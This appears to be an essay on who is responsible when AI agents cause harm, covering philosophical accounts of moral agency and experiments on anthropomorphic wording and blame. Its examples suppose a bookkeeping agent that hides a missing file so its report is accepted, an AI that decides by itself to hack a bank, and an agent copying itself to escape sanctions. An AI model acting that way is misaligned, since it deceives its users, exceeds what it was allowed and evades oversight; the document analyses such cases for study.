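Suppose an investigation goes against the bookkeeping agent from the earlier example. The logs show that it registered the missing March file, and experiments show that it left the gap out of its message so that the bookkeeper would accept the report. She did accept it, her company filed a false tax return, and the tax office fined the company. The developer's lawyer then argues as follows:

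1. The agent intended to mislead the bookkeeper.
2. So the agent is responsible for the false return.
3. So the developer is less responsible for it.

The investigation supports the first line, but not the stronger claim that the agent intended the harm. The agent aimed to get a report accepted, and nobody has shown that it wanted a fine. The second line follows only if anything that acts on an intention can be responsible for the result, and the third only if one party's responsibility reduces everybody else's. So a person can agree that the agent deceived the bookkeeper and still reject the lawyer's conclusion.

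The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* suggests why it is tempting to infer that an agent is responsible for its actions if it can give reasons for them. Until recently, only people could give reasons for their actions, and they could also answer for them, so nobody had to check whether the two abilities go together. The writer accepts that "the model wants to avoid the filter" predicts what a model will do, but objects that such language also "smuggles in an answerable someone". A commenter replies that the wording is a useful metaphor, and that nobody expects a table to walk because it has legs. But some philosophers, such as Cappelen and Dever, think language models literally have intentions, so it matters whether a real intention would be enough for responsibility.

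### What a moral agent needs besides goals

Dennett's intentional stance allows mental words for a very wide range of things, but he did not think that having goals makes a thing responsible. In *Conditions of Personhood* he counted even a potted ivy as a very low-grade intentional system, because one can predict that it will grow around a corner by saying that it "seeks" the light. He held that a moral agent must not only be an intentional system but also be able to take the intentional stance towards others, communicate in language and be conscious of itself in a special way. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, compares artificial agents on this view to infants and complex animals, which have intentions but no moral responsibility.

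Dennett tested the first of these further conditions on the case of a dog that wanted its owner's chair. The dog scratched at the front door, and when its owner got up to let it out, it ran back and took the chair. It seems to have wanted him to believe that it needed to go out. But it may only have learned that scratching brings him to the door, in which case it wanted him to get up but had no goal about what he believed. The same doubt applies to the bookkeeping agent. If its training taught it that users accept reports without gaps, it could have aimed to get the user to accept the report without any view of what she believed. It would then pass Ward and colleagues' test for intention, which concerns the user's decision, but fail Dennett's condition.

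Dennett returned to the subject in a 1997 essay, republished as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). He credited IBM's chess computer Deep Blue with winning a game against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, since none of its designers had found the winning moves. He did not consider this enough for full moral responsibility, because Deep Blue could not examine or criticise the way it chose its moves. Dennett thought that a morally responsible agent needs beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, seemed to him to have such beliefs and desires, but he considered whether it had an excuse, such as something like insanity, training that had left it unable to respond to reasons, or the threat of disconnection.

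Unlike Deep Blue, a language model can discuss its own answers at length. This may still fall short of self-criticism in Dennett's sense, because what the model writes about its choices need not describe them accurately or affect its later choices.

Dennett did not think an agent needed feelings to have a guilty mind, which in English and American law consists of a purpose, a belief or negligence. He thought that Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could have one. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that feeling is essential to moral agency. A moral zombie would act exactly as a moral person does but feel nothing. Véliz says it could not be a moral agent, because nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt some. In her view, if a robot carried heavy groceries for someone whose arms hurt, the person's discomfort would be an instruction to the robot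 and not a reason, since nothing matters to the robot. She cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence without moral emotions is not enough to appreciate morality.

Véliz wrote that one cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. This part of her argument is outdated, because people now often change a chatbot's answer by arguing with it. She could reply that the chatbot still doesn't care about the argument. A harder problem for her is that people do blame those who feel little for others. Dennett pointed out that many people are morally responsible although they cannot imagine themselves in someone else's position.

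*Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* argues that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame. Véliz likewise calls punishing a robot "mere staging", since a robot that doesn't value freedom isn't penalized by losing it.

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, bases her objection on freedom. On the standard account of action that she uses, an agent's mental states cause an outward movement, which affects someone it can help or harm. Johnson accepts that computers meet all the conditions except having mental states, in particular an "intending to act". She imagines John and Jack, who have the same beliefs about Mary and the same desires. John shoots her, while Jack does not. For Johnson, the difference is that John freely formed an intention to act. Some programs also behave in ways nobody can predict,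 but she replies that we have no way of knowing whether this is like human freedom. That is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't establish her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines moral agents without reference to minds. An agent, in the paper's sense, responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if it can do good or evil. Floridi and Sanders call an agent "accountable" for any good or evil of which it is the source, and "responsible" only if it also has the right mental states. A rescue dog that finds a missing person does good in this sense, although it treats the search as a game and deserves no moral praise. When a program does evil, people can modify, isolate or delete it without blaming it,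 much as antivirus software treats an infected file.

Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a fitting target of praise or blame. The dispute is partly about words, because what Floridi and Sanders call accountability is close to causal responsibility, which hardly anyone denies that machines can have. Unlike accountability as Bovens defines it, it doesn't require the agent to explain itself to a forum. An investigator who held their view could trace the false return to the bookkeeping agent and demand changes to it, but the view gives the lawyer no reason to say that the agent deserves the blame.

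### Blame is not a fixed sum

The lawyer's conclusion would not follow even if the agent were as responsible as a human employee. Suppose a manager tells an employee to leave March out of the accounts. The employee knows that this is fraud and could refuse, but does it anyway. Both can be fully to blame. The manager would be no less guilty if he recruited eight more employees into the fraud, although his share would fall from a half to a tenth if blame were a fixed sum divided equally.

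A fine is a fixed sum, so if the developer pays 4,000 euros of a 10,000-euro fine, the company owes only 6,000. A forum's time is also limited, so a board that spends an hour on the agent's motives has one less hour for the developer's tests. Blaming the agent may therefore distract people from the developer without making the developer any less responsible. Surveys would be needed to find out how people actually divide blame.

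In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi considers harms that arise from a network of people and programs, none of which did anything wrong individually. He would by default hold every agent that helped cause the harm fully responsible, whatever it intended. This rule for allocating responsibility departs from the ordinary idea that blame requires fault, and it allows several agents to each bear full responsibility for the same harm.

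Another agent's choice does sometimes lessen a person's responsibility. Suppose a woman lends her car to a sober friend who has always driven carefully, and he deliberately rams a neighbour's fence. She is not to blame, because she could neither foresee nor prevent it. If he had told her beforehand that he meant to do it, she would share the blame, although the choice would still be entirely his. Her excuse in the first case would be the same if a hidden fault in the brakes had sent the car into the fence.

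The developer's responsibility likewise depends on what it could have known and done. If its own tests had shown that the agent hid missing files from users, it could have fixed the training, warned customers or delayed the release. Proof that the agent had a stable goal of getting its reports accepted may make the developer more responsible. Goals predict behaviour, so anyone who knew about this one before the release could to some extent have foreseen the deception. The developer has a better excuse if the goal was discovered only afterwards and no reasonable test would have revealed it.

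### Machines that nobody can predict

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn will often give everyone this excuse. His argument has five premises:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they knowingly and freely control.
2. An ordinary machine's manual gives the operator control by specifying what the machine will do. If someone burns down their house while using a candle normally, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
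3. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation. Since it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable.
4. People often cannot supervise such a machine closely enough to restore control. It may be too fast, have more information than they do or work where no expert is available.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

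He concluded that there is a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. In another, a robot dog learns to gallop to save battery power and runs into a small child.

None of the premises is about what the machine intends. Matthias set aside the question of whether artificial intelligence is "real" intelligence, because the gap concerns the people. The lawyer could drop the claim that the agent is responsible and argue only that the developer lacked control. This would be a better argument, and the agent's intentions would matter only as evidence of what the developer could have predicted. The argument also doesn't depend on learning during use. Many language models no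 longer change their internal settings after release, yet their makers still can't predict every answer.

A reply in Johnson's account is that people can be responsible for releasing something unpredictable even if they could not have predicted the particular harm. She describes a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it intended to kill that child, but they decided what it would do and where it would lie. She also considers a program that breaks into computers and learns better ways of doing so. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it does, but Johnson says this only means that they are "engaging in risky behavior".

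Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He allowed in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without warning buyers of the dangers, but called this a different point and added that there might be no safe alternative. He also dismissed statistical predictions, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts perform almost perfectly doesn't guarantee against an error. But people can be responsible for a risk without such a guarantee. Suppose tests show that one call in 10,000 leads to a wait of more than twenty minutes, and people in the tower call a lift 5,000 times a day. The building's manager can expect such a wait every other day on average. She can't know that the executive will be the one waiting, but she could ask for a rule that sends the nearest lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. If she ignores the problem, she can deserve blame for the missed meeting.

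The reply does not close the gap entirely. Even if the manager had tested the lift properly, added the rule and warned the tenants, a rare combination of events could still strand someone, and nobody may deserve blame. Matthias noted that society already accepts some accidents without a culprit. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. Such cases are not new, though learning machines may make them more common, and victims can still get compensation through insurance or a strict liability rule.

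Deserving blame is also only one thing that may go missing. In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into four:

- A culpability gap opens when it would not be legitimate to blame any person for a harm. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer understand and explain to one another what they did with a machine. A doctor who follows a program's advice may be unable to tell the patient why.
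- A public accountability gap opens when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, for example because a tax office relied on a system that its staff do not understand.
- An active responsibility gap opens when the people who design and use a machine are not aware of their duties to prevent harm, or not able or motivated to fulfil them.

These gaps have different remedies. Insurance pays the victim of a blameless accident but doesn't help a tax official explain a decision. Assigning someone in advance to check for missing files would address the active responsibility gap, and that person could be blamed if they neglected the job.

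### Responsible people who are hard to reach

In many cases there is no gap, because somebody is responsible but avoids having to answer. In 1996 Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies to machine learning. All four could arise in the bookkeeper's case:

- Many hands. One firm trained the language model, another built the bookkeeping agent on top of it and a third connected it to the sales files, so each can point to the other two.
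- Bugs. The developer shrugs off the missing file as the kind of error that all software has.
- The computer as scapegoat. People shift the blame to the computer as if it were a moral actor.
- Ownership without liability. The developer owns the agent and charges for it, but its terms of service deny any responsibility for errors.

The lawyer's argument is an example of the computer as scapegoat. It depends on, or at least benefits from, describing the agent in mental terms, because blaming the agent makes sense only if it seems capable of deserving blame. Calling the error a bug doesn't require such terms. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies the same four barriers to the Therac-25 accidents, so the barriers can arise even with machines that are far from seeming to have a mind.

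Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that humanising AI systems makes it easier for their creators to dodge responsibility. Véliz expects that wrongly treating algorithms as moral agents would encourage the people who design and deploy them to be reckless. Both claims are about how people would react, so an argument about what a moral agent is cannot settle them.

In 2010 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that people should not describe robots as persons or give them legal or moral responsibility for their actions, because people own robots and determine their goals and behaviour, either directly or by deciding how the robots will acquire them. On this view, a maker who builds a robot that can choose its own methods is still responsible for having done so. In 2018 Bryson added that the moral status of AI is a choice for societies rather than a fact to discover,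 and that even if engineers could build a machine that seemed to deserve responsibility, they could decide not to.

### An agent without an owner

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues agree with Bryson that personhood is a choice but think that some AI agents may need a form of it. They imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, it keeps running, and years later it causes harm. Bryson's approach assigns responsibility to the owner, but this agent no longer has one.

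Leibo and colleagues base their proposal on a rule of maritime law that lets a court arrest a ship. Because a ship's owner may be in another country or hidden behind a chain of companies, someone harmed by the ship can sue the ship itself. If nobody comes to defend it, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the claim, and nobody has to believe that the ship has a mind. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent could be subject to sanctions without having a vote.

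This proposal avoids Véliz's objection about punishment. Taking an agent's money can compensate its victims whether or not the agent minds losing it, and switching off a faulty agent prevents further harm. Leibo and colleagues also hope that sanctions will deter other agents and correct the one that caused the harm, which would require the agents' behaviour to respond to penalties.

A simpler solution would be to require every agent to have a human or corporate owner or guardian. Leibo and colleagues think this would often fail, because owners die, hide behind anonymous companies or argue that they could not foresee what their agent did. The third reason is the least convincing, because a legislature could hold owners strictly liable for their agents, whether or not they could foresee what the agents did.

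An agent sanctioned directly might evade the sanction by copying itself under a new name, much as a dishonest business closes and reopens as a new company to escape its debts. Leibo and colleagues therefore want agents either to have identities they can't easily discard or to be able to trade only as members of a supervised network.

They also propose that agents hold money or insurance in advance, modelled on a fund that Roman slave owners could give to slaves who ran a business for them. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. Such a limit could have the same financial effect as the lawyer's conclusion. Suppose a trading agent has a fund of 200,000 euros, earns its owner 3 million and then causes others to lose 1 million. If victims can claim only from the fund, they recover a fifth of their losses and the owner keeps the 3 million. If they can also claim from the owner once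 the fund runs out, they can seek the other 800,000.

The comparison with ships has a similar limit. Arresting a ship works partly because it is valuable and its owner usually wants it back, so the court can put pressure on the owner by holding the ship. An ownerless agent with an empty account has nothing to seize, so a court would have to order whoever runs its servers to shut it down. Leibo and colleagues' argument is strongest for agents whose owners nobody can find. The bookkeeping agent is different because the tax office can write to both the company that used it and the developer that trained it.

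## Experiments on whether wording changes whom people hold responsible

Wasserziehr claims that humanising AI helps its creators dodge responsibility. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of the same system, then asking them who is responsible for what happened. Some experiments so far have found that a more human-like description changes whom people hold responsible, while others have found little or no change.

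### A program that makes portraits

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, after estimating its value at $10,000. Obvious, a Paris art collective, received all the money. It had selected, printed and marketed the picture, apparently using lightly adapted code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist. Christie's, however, had announced that the picture "was created by an artificial intelligence".

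Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested the effect of such descriptions with a story based on this sale. Some participants read that a human artist had used the program as a tool. Others read that the program was itself an artist with human-like qualities. In the story, the picture either sold at a prestigious auction house or broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants, who numbered about 320 judging by the reported statistics, rated the responsibility of the program, the artist who trained it, the technologist who created the learning algorithm, the curator who chose the picture and the crowd whose work supplied the training examples.

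When the story presented the program as an agent, participants gave more responsibility to the program (t = 2.59) and the technologist (t = 3.16), and less to the human artist (t = −3.38). A t value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by chance. In a sample of this size, values beyond about 2 in either direction count as statistically significant. The paper reports a p value of 0.0004 for the program's rating, but a t value of 2.59 corresponds to about 0.01, or 0.005 in a one-sided test. The result is still significant, but the evidence is weaker than a p value of 0.0004 would indicate.

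Participants also divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the people in the story. The artist's share was again smaller when the program was described as an agent, and the technologist's was larger. In both versions, however, participants held the artist more accountable than anyone else.

In this experiment, anthropomorphic wording shifted responsibility from the artist, who used the program, to the technologist, whose role is closest to a developer's. Critics of anthropomorphism usually fear the opposite, that it protects the people who build AI. If people reacted the same way to the bookkeeping agent, calling it an agent would shift responsibility from the company that used it to the firm that built it.

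But the two versions differed in more than vocabulary. A human artist made the picture in one, and the program took over much of that role in the other. Readers who held the human less responsible in the second version may have done so because the human did less.

### A home assistant and the company behind it

*The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility* (Mello et al., 2026) reports two experiments that support the critics more directly. In one, 309 people talked to a chatbot that used either more or less human-like language. Trust in the more human-like version was higher on every measure. How well the chatbot seemed to respond to people's emotions explained the effect of its language on how they behaved towards it.

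In the other experiment, 430 people read six descriptions of good and bad things an AI home assistant had done. The assistant was very human-like, slightly human-like or not human-like at all. Participants blamed the assistant more when it was more human-like. Those who held it more responsible tended to hold the company that created it less responsible (r = −0.68).

Mello et al. treat this correlation as strong evidence that responsibility moves from the company to the AI. But the correlation does not by itself show that anthropomorphism lowered the company's share, because people may already disagree about whether to blame machines or their makers. Suppose four people read about a plain assistant and rate the AI's responsibility at 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, and the company's at 80, 60, 40 and 20. Four others read about a human-like assistant and rate the AI at 30, 50, 70 and 90, but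 the company again at 80, 60, 40 and 20. The human-like version raises the AI's average from 50 to 60 and leaves the company's at 50, yet the correlation between the two ratings across all eight people is −0.98.

A direct test would compare the company's average rating between the human-like and plain versions. The paper's abstract reports that blame of the AI rose with anthropomorphism, but it does not make this comparison for the company. The company's average rating may well have fallen, but the correlation would be much the same if it had not.

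People who see a machine as more human-like do not always hold the people around it less responsible. In another of Epstein and colleagues' experiments, all participants read the same description of the program. Those who saw it as more human-like held it more responsible, but they also held the technologist and the crowd more responsible, and the artist no less responsible.

### The same mistake in different words

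Wording can affect blame even when the facts stay the same, at least when a person causes the accident. Fausey and Boroditsky had people read about a Mrs Smith who reached for a napkin and set a tablecloth on fire. People blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, if they read "she toppled the candle" rather than "the candle toppled". Other researchers later replicated this result.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, ran a similar experiment with a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I. In the scenario, the chatbot recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, several people end up in hospital and one dies. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." Both versions name the company that made the chatbot and mention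 that the victims' families are preparing to sue it.

The participants were 122 students, after the researchers had excluded 35 who did not finish or could not recall the story properly. They rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100, and the average ratings hardly differed between the versions:

| | Chatbot as agent | Chatbot as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| **Company** | 72.1 | 69.3 |
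| **Patients** | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Petersen and Almor nevertheless conclude that the wording mattered. They argue that these averages are not very informative because many answers clustered at values such as 0, 50 and 100. They therefore used a statistical model that allowed the effect of wording to vary with a participant's experience with AI. In this model, participants with little experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version (z = 2.13, p = 0.032), but those with more experience did not. Participants also held the company less responsible in the agent version, especially if they had more experience.

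This is suggestive, but it does not establish the broader claim that the agent wording led all participants to hold the company less responsible. When the effect of wording depends on experience, the model's main estimate for wording applies at only one level of experience. The company's average rating was slightly higher in the agent version. The students also had little experience to compare, with a median self-rating of 10 out of 100. A larger experiment would need to show the same pattern before anyone relied on it.

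In a later dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, Petersen (2025) reports that agentive wording can make an AI seem more responsible for both good and bad outcomes. Such wording also helped readers process sentences in which an AI is the subject of a verb normally reserved for living things. Wording may therefore affect how people understand a sentence about an AI without changing whom they hold responsible.

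*Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* describes an experiment about an adviser whose incorrect medical advice cost a user money. Participants read about a human adviser, an AI described in humanised language or an AI described in mechanical language, then judged blame and financial punishment, among other things. Describing the AI in humanised rather than mechanical language had no significant effect on how they attributed responsibility, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI did.

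### Eight pages about AI

Hou and colleagues tested whether anthropomorphic language in general articles about AI changes people's opinions, whereas the experiments above used descriptions of a particular picture, assistant or mistake. Between January and May 2026, they collected 900 responses online from people in the United States without a background in computer science. They kept the 815 responses from people who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions about the articles.

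Most participants read three articles, seven or eight pages in all, about either large language models or recommendation systems. The researchers had edited the articles into anthropomorphic and non-anthropomorphic versions with the same substance. For example, the anthropomorphic version of one passage says that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version says that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

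Before and after reading, participants considered six short scenarios in which the use of AI led to harm. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies, and the customer has a life-threatening reaction. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible, without ties. The scenarios shown after the reading were different but comparable, so participants could not repeat their earlier answers.

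The anthropomorphic wording made almost no difference to these rankings. Based on the published averages, each party's average rank differed by no more than about 0.02 between the two wordings, on a scale from 1 to 3.

A small difference could mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too imprecise to find one. To tell which, Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In their main analysis, which combined both topics, the data were 6.67 times as likely if wording had no effect on the user's rank as if it had an effect of roughly the size the researchers considered plausible. The ratios were 6.36 for the developer or deployer and 7.32 for the AI. They treat a ratio above 3 as moderate evidence and one between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

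The evidence is weaker for each topic separately:

| Bayes factor in favour of no effect | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|
| **User** | 2.64 | 1.55 |
| **Developer or deployer** | 4.91 | 3.63 |
| **AI system** | 2.82 | 4.33 |

These figures also depend on how large the researchers expected a real effect to be. When they repeated the analysis for each topic and assumed effects would typically be half as large, all six results became inconclusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect, but it does not rule out a small one.

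Hou and colleagues had another 97 participants read unedited articles about severe risks from AI, to check that a single reading session could change opinions. These participants came to see AI's effect on society much less positively, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change, and they had less confidence in safety testing.

However, their rankings of responsibility hardly changed. The evidence moderately favoured no change for the user and for the developer or deployer, and was inconclusive for the AI. Reading the alarming articles therefore changed some opinions about AI, but the results don't show that it can change these rankings. People may have fairly settled views about who is responsible for an accident, or the rankings may be too coarse to register a change.

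### Products, cars and a colleague called Alex-3

*From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether wording affects trust rather than responsibility. People chose between products with anthropomorphic and non-anthropomorphic descriptions, and overall they were no more likely to trust the anthropomorphic ones. The type of product, in combination with the kind of anthropomorphism, seemed to matter more than anthropomorphic language alone. Age was the only demographic factor that significantly correlated with people's preferences.

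Dorsch and Deroy (2025) studied whether calling the AI in cars "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" changes how people evaluate it. Hou and colleagues cite this study and another as finding no overall effect of wording on judgements of AI products. These results don't directly show whether wording changes whom people hold responsible, since a person can distrust a car and still blame its manufacturer for a crash.

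An experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University tested the effect of describing AI as a team member, as companies already do. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports that Wiles's team asked managers in human resources and finance to review documents that contained errors. The team told some managers that an AI tool had created the documents, others that a human team member called Alex had, and others that an AI team member called Alex-3 had. Across the 813 reliable responses, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

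The result was different for managers whose organisations already had AI employees. When these managers thought Alex-3 had written the documents, they checked them 16 percent less intensively than when they thought an AI tool had. They also assigned less accountability to themselves and more to the AI. One manager described an AI agent at work called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

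This is some of the best evidence that a description can affect how people do their work. But the researchers randomly assigned the description, not whether a manager's organisation had AI employees, and organisations that list software alongside their staff may differ from others in many ways. Working with an AI employee may make the description more believable, but the subgroup result alone cannot establish this.

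### Why the results disagree

The studies probably disagree because some researchers changed only the words while others also changed the story. Epstein and colleagues' participants read about either a human artist using a tool or a program that was itself an artist. These versions differ in what each party did, so people can reasonably assign responsibility differently. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) likewise found large shifts in blame between a human and an AI when the AI's agency varied. Petersen and Almor kept the events nearly the same and found almost no difference in average ratings.

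In the folder agent example, "The agent decided that the price list was old" and "the clean-up routine classified the price list as old" describe the same event. "The accountant told the agent to delete everything with 'old' in its name" describes a different one, in which the accountant chose the rule that caused the loss. If people blame her more after reading the third description, they are responding to what she did.

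The effect of wording may also depend on whether it describes the harm itself. Hou and colleagues' participants read general articles about AI, then considered unrelated accidents described to everyone in the same words. An effect would have had to carry over from an explanation of how language models work to a restaurant's mistake about allergies. The result therefore applies better to general articles about what AI "thinks" than to an incident report that begins "the agent ignored the request", but the study tested only one sitting, whereas the public reads such articles over years.

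Human-like design may have a stronger effect than a human-like description. Mello et al. found that people trusted a chatbot more after it talked to them in a more human-like way, while Inie et al. found no overall increase in trust when people only read anthropomorphic descriptions of products. In the earlier experiment with the self-driving car Iris, a name and a voice also increased trust. Readers can easily skim past a verb such as "understands", whereas people experience a chatbot's warmth directly when they talk to it. However, these studies involved different products and people, and trust in a system need not change together with judgments about who is responsible.

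Rankings can hide changes that ratings would reveal. For example, someone might rate a developer's responsibility at 80, the user's at 50 and the AI's at 10, then change these to 65, 50 and 40 after reading an anthropomorphic article. The order is the same, so a ranking would show no change. A ranking also forces one party down whenever another moves up, although people can blame one party more without blaming another less. However, Petersen and Almor used ratings and still found almost equal averages, so rankings cannot explain all the disagreement.

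Sample size may also explain some of this. Epstein and colleagues found an effect on the program's rating of about 0.3 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary. Petersen and Almor could easily have missed an effect of that size, because a simple comparison of averages with their 122 participants would detect it only about one time in three. Hou and colleagues had 718 participants in their four main groups, enough to detect it about 97 percent of the time if it had carried over to their rankings.

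Another possible explanation is that some non-anthropomorphic texts also name a company. When Hou and colleagues changed "smart engines" to algorithms "that companies use" in an article on recommendation systems, they removed an anthropomorphic description and also mentioned the people behind the system. If participants had then held developers more responsible, either change could have been the cause. Both changes should shift responsibility towards the company, yet they had no detectable effect on the developer's rank. A company's name might have more effect in a report about a particular accident than in a general article. Petersen and Almor's experiment can't show whether it does, because both versions name the company.

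Finally, reading one article may do little to change habits formed over years. Even participants who read the non-anthropomorphic articles had probably heard many times that AI "thinks" or "decides", and they could easily supply these words themselves. Wiles's result for managers whose organisations already have AI employees fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that repeated exposure has an effect, and Freire and colleagues say that controlled and longitudinal research is still needed to establish what anthropomorphic framing causes and how long its effects last.

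### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test most of these explanations together by varying one feature of an incident report at a time. Suppose everyone reads that a folder agent deleted a price list and that a partner firm missed a deadline as a result. The report uses mental words for the agent or avoids them, and it either names the company that turned off the confirmation prompt or does not:

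| | Company named | Company not named |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental words** | "The design company had turned off the confirmation prompt. The agent thought the price list was old and decided to delete it." | "The confirmation prompt was off. The agent thought the price list was old and decided to delete it." |
| **No mental words** | "The design company had turned off the confirmation prompt. The clean-up routine matched the price list and removed it." | "The confirmation prompt was off. The clean-up routine matched the price list and removed it." |

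The researchers could add two more variations. To test human-like design, they would show half the participants an apology from an agent called Pip and the other half only the path of the deleted file. To test a change in the story, they would tell half the participants that the accountant had chosen the rule for deleting files and the other half that the agent had written the rule itself. Combining all four features gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions.

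After reading their report, participants would all receive the same list of the parties involved, so they could assign responsibility to the company even if the report had not named it. They would rate the agent, the accountant, the company and the developer separately, then rank them and divide a claim for compensation among all but the agent. They would also choose who should have to explain the loss to the partner firm, and could choose someone other than the party they blame most.

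Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If the answers changed only with who wrote the rule, people would be responding to the events and not to the vocabulary. If mental words lowered the company's rating only when the report did not name it, writers could keep using such words as long as they named the company. If Pip's apology shifted blame but "thought" and "decided" did not, the concern would be mainly about product design. If the ratings changed while the rankings stayed the same, Hou and colleagues' measure may have been too coarse.

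The experiment would need about 3,140 people, or nearly 200 for each version, to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations four times out of five. All four comparisons can use the same people because each feature divides the whole sample in half. Testing whether one feature changes the effect of another takes more people. For example, if naming the company changed the effect of mental words by 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need about 12,500 people to detect this equally reliably.

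A single incident report still couldn't show the effects of years of exposure. To study longer exposure, researchers could work with companies that are about to introduce AI agents. They could randomly give some teams an agent with a name and a place on the organisation chart, and others the same software as an unnamed tool. Over the following year, they could record how many of the agent's errors each team misses and whom its members ask for an explanation when an error is found.

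## How people divide blame between a machine, its user and its developer

Changing only the wording of a story has had small or uncertain effects on blame, but changing who did what has had large ones. A psychological theory helps to explain why. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe the judgements that lead people to blame someone, in what they call the path model of blame. The order of the steps matters, as Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) had explained in an earlier chapter. If no agent caused an event, for example, nobody needs to ask whether an agent meant to cause it. People who learn of a harm ask:

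1. Causality. Did an agent bring it about?
2. Intentionality. Did the agent do so on purpose?
3. Reasons, if the agent acted on purpose. A good justification leaves minimal blame, and an unjustified act earns the most.
4. Obligation, if the agent did not act on purpose. Should the agent have prevented the harm?
5. Capacity, again if the agent did not act on purpose. Could the agent have prevented it?

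In the folder example, the IT manager who turned off the confirmation prompt did not mean to lose the price list. People would therefore ask whether the manager should have protected the company's files and could have done so, and the answer to both is yes. The accountant didn't know about the prompt, so could hardly have prevented the loss.

Stafford (2015), in *Persuasive blame and third party blame*, points out that in this model people always blame an agent, never an object or an action. Seeing a mind in a machine therefore makes it possible to blame the machine. A colleague who thinks of the folder agent as a kind of printer will rule it out at the first step and look for a person to blame, while one who thinks it has a mind may go on to ask whether it meant to delete the file or should have checked first.

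### A bank hack with the roles changed

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado report five experiments on how people apply such judgements to an AI and the people around it. The experiments used versions of one story, in which somebody hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. Participants in the United Kingdom and the United States rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much blame it deserved.

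In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI worked out for itself that hacking bank accounts was the best way. On average, participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and the user 45. Of their explanations, 26 percent mentioned intention or foresight, 20 percent mentioned the AI's autonomy and 18 percent mentioned rule-breaking.

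The next experiment compared this version with two others, using about 160 new participants. When Henry ordered the AI to break into the bank, the ratings reversed, with 47 for the AI and 87 for Henry. In the other new version, Henry told the AI that he hoped to raise money for a political campaign, but didn't ask it to do anything. The AI decided by itself to seek money and influence, and hacked the bank. The AI received 73 points, about the same as when it had chosen only the method, and Henry received 49.

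Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. The average blame ratings were:

| What happened | Henry | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Henry ordered the hacking and the AI did it** | 87 | 47 |
| **The AI ordered the hacking and Henry did it** | 87 | 57 |
| **Henry asked for money and the AI chose to hack** | 50 | 74 |
| **The AI asked for money and Henry chose to hack** | 94 | 26 |

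When only one party chose the crime, participants blamed that party more. When one ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human, Henry, more whether he gave the order or followed it. They also blamed a person more than an AI for the same act, giving Henry 94 points for choosing to hack and the AI 74. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a person to deviate from an instruction.

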